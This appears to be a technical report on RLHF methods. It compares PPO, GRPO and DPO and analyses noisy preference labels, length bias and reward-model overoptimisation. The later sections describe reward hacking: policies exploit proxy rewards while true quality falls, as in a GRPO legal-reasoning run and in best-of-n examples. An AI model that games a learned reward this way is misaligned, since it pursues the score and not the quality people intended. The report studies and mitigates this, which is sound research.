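PPO and GRPO beat DPO from all four starting points. All three methods generated the same number of responses, so the difference comes from when the policy generated them and how training used them. DPO trained on only two of the eight responses to each prompt, while PPO and GRPO trained on all eight. All three methods used the same policy learning rate on the two Instruct models, so it can't explain the gap there.

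GRPO's lead over PPO is less certain. Averaged over a wider set of seven benchmarks, it was usually one to three points, and PPO won on chat, 37.4 to 35.8, when the Llama Instruct model answered without planning. Each update used 512 rollouts. With that many, Wei and colleagues found PPO ahead on terminal tasks and roughly level in single-turn maths. PPO results also depend on how well the critic is set up. Wei and colleagues trained theirs before the main run and tuned its learning rate, and PPO could easily score a few points lower with a less well-prepared critic.

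Without supervised fine-tuning, PPO failed on the Qwen base model. Its chat average was −19.4, barely above the untrained model's −20.8, while GRPO reached 29.0. The average can be negative because one of the benchmarks runs from −100 to 100. On the Llama base model, the scores were close, with PPO at 13.4 and GRPO at 15.6. The single failed run shows that PPO can go wrong in a setting where GRPO works, but not that PPO is unsuitable for base models.

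### When the extra cost is worth paying

A critic is most useful when each rollout takes a lot of compute and only a few hundred are feasible per update, as with agents that work for dozens of turns. In short maths problems with a thousand or more rollouts per update, GRPO does as well without the compute and memory a critic needs. If a developer does use a critic, relying on it lightly is safer. In the control tasks, using the critic only as a baseline, with $\lambda = 1$, scored within 0.004 of light reliance at every batch size. For language models, moderate reliance did slightly better at the smallest maths batches, so tuning the degree of reliance may help.

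Fresh samples are useful if the policy already succeeds some of the time and its new responses can be scored without much compute or labor. Stored human labels can't score new responses, since they apply only to the responses that people compared. Where a reward model or verifier is available, refreshing DPO's pairs about every 10 steps is a sensible compromise between offline and fully online training. Offline training remains reasonable for very weak models, quick trials and projects that can't score new text.

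These recommendations rest on models of at most 8 billion parameters, mostly tested on maths problems or graded by other language models. The crossover batch sizes could be quite different for a frontier model, which starts with a higher success rate and takes on longer tasks. Many of the comparisons used one to three seeds, and small differences on judged benchmarks can be noise. Sun and colleagues compared two training datasets over three runs each. Scores on MT-Bench, a popular chat benchmark, varied too much to tell the datasets apart, although the reward used in training clearly distinguished them.

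No study in this report compares PPO with semi-online DPO. Wei and colleagues tested critics but not DPO, and Lanchantin and colleagues tested sample freshness without including PPO. Bhaskar and colleagues compared PPO with DPO but never refreshed the DPO pairs. A developer who has the resources for a critic or fresh pairs, but not both, therefore has no direct evidence about which to choose.

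## When preference labels are wrong

Preference labels are often wrong, although we assumed an accurate training signal when comparing critics and fresh samples. DPO trains directly on the mislabeled pairs, while the same errors affect PPO and GRPO through a reward model fitted to those pairs.

### How often annotators disagree

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labelled each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. On average, two experts agreed on 71.4% of the pairs, and all three agreed on 57.8%. Agreement was lowest on topics such as the arts and daily life. *TaP* (2025) found agreement close to 80% among people comparing responses from two language models. People's own preferences also change between sessions. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated their comparisons after three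 days, they chose the same side in 68% of 75 cases, and in only 59% of those where their first preference had been slight.

You can't distinguish labeling errors from real differences in preference using agreement rates alone. Suppose every pair has a clearly better response and each expert picks the wrong one 17% of the time. Two experts then agree on about 72% of pairs. They would agree just as often if nobody made a mistake and 83% of experts preferred one response to the other. The Bradley–Terry model already allows for the second case, because it treats a preference as a probability.

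Some labels are plainly wrong. *RE-PO* (2025) gives an example from UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with AI-generated labels. The prompt asks for only a single number from 1 to 14. The response labeled as preferred gives the right number, then adds a long series of other problems, many with wrong answers.

Asking annotators to explain their choices may not catch such mistakes. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses and then justify some of their choices. In 200 trials, the justification page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice. Participants noticed the swap in 9% of these trials.

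### What random flips do to the loss

Let $P$ be the probability that an annotator prefers the first response in a pair, and suppose that a random fraction $e$ of labels flip. The recorded label favours the first response if the annotator preferred it and the label stayed intact, or if the annotator preferred the second and the label flipped:

$$P' = P(1-e) + (1-P)\,e = P + (1-2P)\,e$$

The logistic loss is lowest when the model's probability matches the frequency in the data, so a model that fits the data perfectly learns $P'$ instead of $P$. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves this for DPO. With $P = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$, the fitted probability is 0.74. The implied reward margin, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

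| True preference | Margin, no flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| P = 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.66 |
| P = 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 | 0.83 |

The better response still scores higher as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, but every margin shrinks, and the largest ones shrink most. With 20% of labels flipped, no margin can exceed $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39, however obvious the preference.

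In DPO the margin is $\beta$ times the difference between two log ratios. At $\beta = 0.1$, the target difference for the $P = 0.9$ pair falls from 22 to 10.5, so the policy stays closer to the reference model. A reward model's loss has the same form, so its margins shrink in the same way. In PPO, the reward differences are then smaller while the KL penalty is unchanged, so the policy also moves less. GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels any uniform shrinkage in the rewards.

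With unlimited data, then, random flips keep DPO and PPO too close to the reference model but don't reverse the preferences they learn, and a smaller $\beta$ would offset much of the effect. Any gap between DPO and the reward-model methods must come from finite data, overfitting, or how each model extrapolates to unlabelled responses.

Overfitting is a risk because most pairs have only one label. A model large enough to memorise the pairs can lower its loss by giving each one a very large margin in the direction of its label, even when the label is wrong. DPO's weighting adds to this risk because, once the policy has learned a margin of 2 in favour of the better response, a pair with a flipped label gets about seven times the weight of a correctly labelled one.

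### DPO on flipped labels

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) published a fairly clean test of the effect of wrong labels in October, in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained a Qwen2.5-1.5B model with LoRA on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, flipped up to 30% of the labels at random and repeated each run with three seeds. On 2,000 prompts, a separate reward model then compared the trained model's answers with those of a model trained by DPO for two epochs (passes over the data) on the original labels. A win rate of 50% means the two models are equally good.

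| Plain DPO | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate after one epoch | 37.8% | 33.6% | 30.1% | 26.4% |
| Win rate after two epochs | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Accuracy on unflipped test pairs, two epochs | 66.7% | 65.5% | 64.8% | 65.3% |

The win rate fell by 15 points while accuracy hardly changed. This follows from the algebra if the policy still orders responses correctly but has not moved far enough towards the better ones. Stopping early also reduced the win rate, which was lower after one epoch on the original labels than after two epochs with 20% of the labels flipped. Accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore a poor way to monitor label errors in DPO.

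The second epoch helped at every flip rate, by 12 points with no flips and 8 points with 30%. But Liang and colleagues found that extra epochs hurt when they flipped 20% of the labels in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. Mistral-7B's win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries fell from 56.8% after one epoch to 48.6% after three, and Llama-2-7B's fell from 42.4% to 39.2%. With no added flips, a second epoch had raised Llama-2-7B's win rate from 49.0% to 53.6%. Memorisation would explain the decline with flipped labels. Luo and colleagues' small adapters were still far from fitting their data after one epoch, so they had more to gain from a second. A developer with doubtful labels should probably judge generated responses after each epoch instead of fixing the number of epochs in advance.

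The damage also varies by task. In the same experiments by Liang and colleagues, flipping 40% of labels lowered Mistral-7B's score by 8 points on dialogue and 13 on summaries. The dialogue test may have understated the loss because it compared responses with those of an old OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, which Mistral beat about 90% of the time before any labels were flipped.

### Reward models on flipped labels

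Wu ran the closest equivalent for reward models, using 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The two models were Gemma-2-2B and a text encoder with 86 million parameters. Flipping 10% of the labels reduced the encoder's accuracy on test pairs by only 0.9 points, and accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% flipped. The average reward margin halved when 16% of labels were flipped for the encoder and 33% for Gemma.

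The formula puts the halving point at 25% or earlier for a perfect fit, so Gemma's margins held up better than it predicts. Finite training must account for the difference, but the experiment doesn't show how. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a Llama-3.1-8B reward model scored 84.3% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and 75.7% when half its training labels were replaced with arbitrary ones. About half of the arbitrary labels would still be correct, so this is closer to flipping 25% of the labels than 50%.

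Random flips changed how the small model ranked responses as well as the size of its scores. The correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped, as the model came to rely more on surface features. With 30% of labels flipped at random, it ordered 20% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. That figure rose to 40% when the flipped pairs were the 30% with the smallest margins, but only to 23% when they were the 30% with the largest. Real annotators err most on close calls, so experiments with uniform flips may understate the harm.

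To test how this affects a policy's output, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to select the highest-scoring response from increasingly large samples. The model trained on the original labels then scored the selected responses. The benefit of choosing from more responses shrank as more labels were flipped, and disappeared at 50%. Uniformly smaller margins can't explain this, because they wouldn't change which response scores highest. The faulty models' own scores kept rising with the number of candidates, so a developer watching them would have seen steady improvement.

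This test selects responses from a fixed model and judges their quality with another reward model. None of these experiments trains a policy with PPO or GRPO on a reward model fitted to flipped labels, so the size of the damage in that case is unknown. Training can exploit a reward model's errors more thoroughly than selecting among 64 responses can.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

If the flip rate is known, a developer can undo the average effect of the flips. Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, combines the loss for the recorded label with the loss for its reverse. With $m$ for the implicit reward margin in favour of the labelled response and $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the ordinary DPO loss, it is

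$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(m) - e\,\ell(-m)}{1-2e}$$

At $e = 0.2$, the weights are 1.33 on the recorded label and −0.33 on its reverse. Averaged over flips, the loss for the true label gets a weight of 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, and the loss for the false one gets 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0. The expected loss therefore equals the loss with clean labels. The same correction works for a reward model.

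It does give each pair a larger gradient, which starts at 1.67 times that of ordinary DPO and never falls below a third, whereas DPO's fades to zero as the margin grows. A model that can memorise its data will keep widening the margin on every pair, including the flipped ones.

The correction also depends on a good estimate of $e$. If a developer assumes 20% flips when the real rate is 10%, the corrected loss for a pair with $P = 0.9$ has a target probability of 1.03. No model can reach that target, so the margin grows without limit.

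Conservative DPO (cDPO), an older method, uses weights of 0.8 and 0.2 instead. Smoothing the labels this way stops the model from becoming overconfident but shrinks the margins a second time. On average, smoothing by $e$ on top of flips at rate $e$ is the same as training ordinary DPO with flips at rate $2e(1-e)$.

Luo and colleagues gave both methods the true flip rate and trained them for two epochs. The table also includes two methods that estimate which labels are wrong, PLC-DPO and their own RW-DPO.

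| Win rate after two epochs | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Robust DPO recovered most of the loss at 10% flips and about a third of it at 30%. The cDPO results fit the formula well. The three cDPO runs are equivalent to plain DPO with 18%, 32% and 42% flips, and their win rates lie close to the line through DPO's results. This is further evidence that shrinking margins, rather than memorised errors, caused most of the loss in this experiment.

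### Correcting individual pairs

RW-DPO replaces the single flip rate with a reliability weight $w$ for every pair, and models the probability of the recorded label as

$$w\,p + (1-w)(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the policy's own probability for that label. A pair with $w = 1$ trains as in DPO, one with $w = 0.5$ has no effect, and one with $w = 0$ trains in reverse. Training starts with plain DPO. After that, a pair keeps its full weight unless the policy strongly contradicts its label.

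In *PLC-DPO*, published in August 2026, Cho, Ahn and Yun similarly use the policy's margin to estimate whether each label is right, flipped or effectively a tie. They then blend the ordinary DPO loss, the reversed loss and a loss that discourages large margins. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B this way on UltraFeedback for one epoch and compared it with one-epoch DPO on the original labels, using the 80 questions of the Vicuna benchmark. ROPO, also in the table, reduces the weight of pairs that strongly contradict the model and filters out those with the highest loss. Dr. DPO guards against a worst-case mix of errors.

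| Win rate on Vicuna, one epoch | 5% flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 66.9% | 65.6% | 71.3% | 61.9% |
| ROPO | 55.6% | 55.0% | 65.0% | 56.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 51.3% | 46.3% | 43.1% | 33.8% |

PLC-DPO looks almost immune to flipped labels here, but the test is small, and in another experiment its Vicuna score had a standard deviation of 7 points across three seeds. On the 2,000 prompts that Luo and colleagues used, PLC-DPO's win rate after one epoch fell from 48.5% with no flips to 32.6% with 30% of labels flipped, and RW-DPO's fell from 48.8% to 31.6%. Both win rates stayed level under flips only after the second epoch. These methods judge labels by the policy's own margins, which are not very informative until the policy has learned something.

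Neither method probably succeeds mainly by finding the wrong labels. RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped pairs and 11% to 13% of the others, so at best half its flags were right. In the same runs, PLC-DPO applied its correction to flipped pairs no more often than chance, yet its policy did just as well. Cho, Ahn and Yun measured better targeting in their own runs. Both methods also beat DPO when nobody had flipped any labels, and both ordered the test pairs less accurately. They may partly work by moving the policy further, which plain DPO could also do with a smaller $\beta$ or more training. The measured advantage over DPO also depends on the judge. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the original labels, PLC-DPO beat DPO on 77% of Vicuna comparisons with the usual reward model as judge, but on 61% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

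No method can find every flipped label from one label per pair. Luo and colleagues show that when a label has a 50% chance of being flipped, the best possible guess about whether it was flipped is wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, even with the true reward function. Here $d$ is the true margin and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. The error probability is 10% for a margin of 2.2 and 40% for a margin of 0.4.

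### Length and other shared biases

Randomly flipped labels partly cancel out over many pairs, but a preference that annotators share does not. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews earlier findings that preferred responses tend to be longer, and that training on human feedback can greatly amplify a slight skew. The skew varies in size, and in the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, preferred responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

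Suppose annotators respond to true quality $r$ plus a small bonus $b$ for each extra word. The probability that they prefer the first response is then

$$\sigma\big(\Delta r + b\,\Delta\text{length}\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is the first response's value minus the second's. This is a perfectly ordinary Bradley–Terry model, just with the wrong reward. If the shorter response is better by 0.5 but the longer one has 100 more words, a bonus of 0.01 per word turns the margin into 0.5 in favour of the longer one, and 62% of labels will favour it. More data only makes the model surer of the wrong order.

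In the flip formula, $e$ is above one half for pairs like this, even if it is low across the whole dataset. Robust DPO applies one value of $e$ to every pair, so it can enlarge the margins but not reverse their sign. Luo and colleagues show this in a simulation where the true preference is a known direction in feature space and flips depend on an irrelevant feature. The angle between the learned and true directions averaged 34 degrees for both DPO and robust DPO, and 9 degrees for a model trained on the correct labels. RW-DPO reduced it only to 32 degrees.

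Correcting for label errors can be worse than not correcting for them when the errors depend on length. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's data and flipped labels to favour shorter responses. When they flipped 20% or more, the corrected method, Dr. DPO, was less accurate than plain DPO.

A developer who knows about a bias, such as one toward longer answers, can try to remove it, but longer answers are sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which two ways of removing the link between length and reward lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled failures on prompts where annotators had good reason to prefer the longer response. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tests another approach, which uses each pair's features to estimate the probability that its label was flipped. This works only if the chosen features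 capture the bias.

Collecting more labels per pair helps with random errors. If three annotators each make independent mistakes 20% of the time, their majority is wrong about 10% of the time. The share of votes can also serve as a soft label. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) multiplies the DPO margin by $2\hat{p}-1$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share that favoured the winner, so an evenly split pair has no effect on training. But if all three annotators like long answers, they may all choose the longer answer even when it is worse. AI annotators agreed with each other more than 90% of the time in *TaP*, which could be due to accurate judgement or shared biases.

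## When training pushes too hard on a learned reward

A reward model can mislead training even when every preference label is correct. It learns from responses that existed before the policy's training began, and its test set usually comes from the same source. As training changes the policy, the policy starts to write responses unlike any of those, and the ones that the reward model overrates become more common. This leads to *overoptimisation*, in which the proxy reward (the score that training maximises) keeps rising while the true reward (the quality that score should measure) falls.

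### Why test accuracy wears off

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives answer length as an example. Suppose the longer answer is always the better one in the training data. A reward model can predict the labels well, including those in the test set, by learning that longer answers are better. The policy then learns to write answers far longer than any in the data. At that length, extra words no longer help, but the reward model's score still goes up.

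More labels from the same source don't necessarily fix this. A reward model that can't represent human preferences exactly fits them best where it has the most data. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that unlimited preference pairs from the starting policy produce the best approximation for that policy's responses, which is generally not the best one for the responses the policy writes later in training.

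Independent noise in the scores does less harm. If the score $s$ is the true reward plus a random error, both normally distributed and averaging zero, the expected true reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid s] = s\,\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of the reward and the error. With equal variances, half of any gain in the score is real. The true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls, so a fall must come from errors of another kind, such as the length example.

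### The gold reward model experiment

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall with a design that many later studies copied. Human judgements throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labelled the one the gold model scored higher as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

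The experiments also used the same proxies for best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates $n$ responses, and the sampler keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence between the distribution of selected responses and the policy's own distribution is $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$.

With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed

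$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The reward is zero at the start, and each method has its own fitted $a$ and $b$. The reward rises faster early on when $a$ is larger and starts to decline sooner when $b$ is larger. Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fit the data, not because they derived them from a theory. However, they proposed the best-of-n formula after sampling up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

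Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n sampling:

$$a - 2b\,d = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d^* = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R^* = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

For PPO:

$$a - b\log d - b = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d^* = e^{\,a/b - 1}, \qquad R^* = b\,d^*$$

(A caption in the paper gives $a/2b$ as the maximum best-of-n score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

Suppose $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$ in a PPO run. The true reward peaks at 1.36 when $d = e \approx 2.72$, a KL divergence of 7.4. It falls back to its starting value at $d = e^2 \approx 7.39$, a KL divergence of about 55. If $b$ is 0.4 instead, the peak moves to a KL divergence of 20 and a reward of 1.79, so a modest improvement in the reward model allows much more training before the true reward starts to fall. For best-of-n sampling with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the true reward reaches its peak of 1 at a KL divergence of 4, or about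 147 responses. With 10,000 responses, it falls to 0.81.

One prompt in the best-of-n runs was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten responses, a small proxy gave its highest score, 0.23, to a sponge, which the gold model scored 0.48. Out of 100, the top response was a muddled sentence about tornadoes that scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model. Single prompts don't follow the curve closely, however, and with 30,000 responses the gold score was back up to 0.55.

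Larger proxy reward models did better. In PPO, $a$ was nearly the same at every proxy size, while $b$ fell smoothly as size increased. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, even large reward models were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but making four passes over the same ones did not. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it was better to begin with, but its reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

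PPO moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for another. The gold model is also only a stand-in for human judgment, so the experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want, including the biases that annotators share.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO also suffers from over-optimisation, even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a variant that ignores a pair once its margin is large enough. They ran each method with seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the models'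 summaries with those in the dataset, and the win rate served as the true reward.

With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When $\beta$ was small, most runs peaked after only a quarter of the data. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and its win rate declined almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no decline under IPO. The PPO formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n sampling, fitted about equally well, so the fit is not evidence that DPO resembles PPO in particular.

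Accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor way to detect this decline, just as it was for flipped labels. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between the accuracy of the implicit reward and the win rate for DPO and SLiC.

An offline method such as DPO can overoptimise because its loss covers only the labelled responses. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, A, B and C, where one annotator prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has labelled C. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy does too. The loss is the same for probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 as for 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, so it doesn't discourage the policy from favouring C, even if C is nonsense.

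The example uses contradictory labels for simplicity, but the same effect can occur without them. The DPO loss can fall while both responses in a pair become less probable, and the lost probability has to go to other responses. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two sequences. Under all three losses, both sequences lost probability and some unlabelled sequences gained a substantial share of it.

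PPO generates new responses and shifts probability towards those the reward model overrates. DPO never evaluates new responses, so which ones become more likely depends on how the network generalises. It often favours simple features such as length, especially in smaller models. Penalising length during training changed the curve but didn't remove the decline.

### GRPO and uncertain scores

GRPO also trains on whatever the reward model overrates, and because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores, a small error can count as much as a large one. If seven of eight responses get the same score and the reward model overrates the eighth, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65 however small the error. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) similarly argues that standardisation ignores how reliable each score is, so the policy may learn most from the responses whose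 scores are least certain.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, concentrate on the sign of the advantage. A wrong sign makes a bad response more probable instead of less. They used Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and calculated how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to flip each sign:

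$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar{h} \rVert}$$

Here $h_j$ is the reward model's internal representation of response $j$, and $\bar{h}$ is the group average. The sign of an advantage is easy to flip when the advantage is small and the response is unusual. The method multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, which shrinks these easily flipped advantages and can reverse their sign. On summarization and chat, it had the highest win rate in most settings, as judged by a gold model, and it needs no extra reward model or labels.

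A crude proxy reward can fail quickly. *Better Call Reward* (2026) used GRPO to train a model on legal reasoning, with a handmade reward based on surface features. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL estimate was still below 0.01. A learned reward model should be harder to exploit, but the run shows that a small KL value doesn't rule out this kind of failure.

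### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

The KL penalty is the standard safeguard, and Gao and colleagues tested it by varying its strength in PPO. A stronger penalty stopped the policy closer to its starting point. At any given distance, though, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty, and the proxy reward was higher with it. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping, but Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their PPO settings. In the PPO example with $b = 0.5$, holding the policy at a KL divergence of 7.4 preserves the full gain of 1.36, while holding it at 1 allows a gain of only 1. The developer can't tell which KL divergence gives the largest gain without some measure of true quality.

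The formula for the ideal KL-penalised policy shows what the penalty can't prevent. As *GARDO* (2025) notes for image generators, the probabilities of two responses satisfy

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{\,(\hat r(y_1) - \hat r(y_2))/\beta}$$

where $\hat r$ is the proxy reward. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model, the proxy alone decides between them. When $\beta$ is 0.05 and the worse response scores 0.2 too high, it becomes 55 times as likely as the better one. The penalty protects against responses that the reference model considers improbable, whether they are good or bad.

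A strong penalty can also limit how much a policy gains from a good reward signal. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories using online DPO, with a language model judging each newly generated pair. Each policy's Elo rating came from comparisons of the stories by a separate 32-billion-parameter gold model. Reducing the penalty coefficient $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak rating from under 400 to over 1,100, though the runs may have ended before the weakly penalised policy began to decline. In a simplified verifier experiment, *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that a stronger penalty cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because ordinary training was already suppressing an exploit that the starting policy used.

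*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a policy closer to its reference model during offline DPO did not make later online training safer.

Some alternatives to a KL penalty let the policy move further from its starting point. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change in the policy would lose most of the score. They penalise the squared length of the gradient to steer training towards flatter regions. This gave better GPT-judged win rates than a KL penalty and needs no reference model. However, each update requires a second gradient calculation, raising the compute for training the policy from 6N to about 12N per token. Their theory covers only sharp peaks, so a broad bias, such as a preference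 for long answers, could survive.

### Benchmark accuracy and policy quality

A developer choosing a reward model usually starts with its benchmark accuracy. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark in which the model must usually pick the one correct response out of four, tests how well that accuracy predicts results in use. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 sampling. The scores predicted PPO results less well. In runs with 17 reward models, the weakest ones gave poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced policies of similar quality. Some high-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy or had learned from different prompts.

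*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found weaker correlations between benchmark scores and PPO results for individual users' preferences. The rank correlation was 0.37 for its own benchmark and 0.03 and 0.14 for two others.

One explanation is that accuracy ignores the size of the differences between scores. If a reward model ranks eight responses perfectly but scores them all between 0.50 and 0.51, the policy gradient is tiny. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as

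$$\big(\text{average variance of the scores}\big)^{-1/3}$$

where the variance is over the policy's own responses to each prompt. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this lower bound.

Experiments tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using a critic-free method similar to GRPO and a gold model for the true reward. The reward models were trained on different mixtures of the starting policy's responses and responses from a public dataset. Another reward compressed the gold model's scores, so it ranked all responses correctly but barely separated good ones from bad.

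| Reward used in training | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses | Variance of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| Trained on half of each | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| Trained only on the dataset's responses | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| Gold model | 100% | 100% | 0.26 |
| Gold model, compressed | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

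The compressed gold model improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, one of the learned proxies worked better than the gold model itself. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, but this is weak evidence about the effect of accuracy, because Razin and colleagues deliberately built the compressed model to be accurate but slow to improve the policy. Over longer training, inaccurate proxies can still cause true reward to decline.

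Reward variance may matter less in GRPO, which cancels uniform compression of rewards within a group. The gap between the two accuracy columns matters for any online method, because the reward model scores only the policy's responses during training. The reward model that was most accurate on the dataset's responses was the least accurate on the policy's.

Raychev and colleagues found a similar reversal with judges that choose between two stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning first, and others gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed test set, but policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached higher peak ratings in seven of eight comparisons. Even among checkpoints of a single reasoning judge, the one with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the one with 82.3%.

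The gold model in that study also gave only verdicts, which could favour judges of the same kind. A different judge preferred the verdict-only policies' stories in just 42 of 80 comparisons. In one setting, the gold model gave high ratings to the stories from the verdict-only policy's best checkpoint, although 94% of them opened with the same line. A high rating from a gold model therefore doesn't rule out a fault that a person would notice after reading a few samples.

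### What ensembles recover

If several reward models make different mistakes, disagreement between them can be a sign that a score is unreliable. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three common ways to combine their scores: take the average, take the lowest score, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. Suppose three models score one response 1.0, 1.2 and 2.6, and another 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6. The first response ranks higher by the average, 1.6 to 1.5, but the second ranks higher by the lowest score, 1.4 to 1.0, and by the average minus half the variance, about 1.50 to 1.35.

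None of these rules helps when every model overrates the same response. According to the studies reviewed in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), ensembles work better if their members come from separate pretraining runs, not just separate fine-tuning runs, but even these members share some failures. In one study, the ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors.

The extra scoring also takes more compute and memory. Replacing one reward model with five, each the size of the policy, raises GRPO's compute from 12N to 20N per token, which matches PPO with one reward model and a full-size critic. At 7 billion parameters, the memory for the models rises from 140 GB to 196 GB. A developer with that much compute might do better with a single larger reward model. In the story-writing experiments, a 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak rating of 1,488 with a verdict-only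 judge of its own size and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter one.

### What retraining the reward model recovers

The most direct remedy is to collect new labels on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model. If the formula for PPO holds afresh after each retraining, and the distances $d$ add up, dividing a run into $k$ equal stages gives

$$R = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

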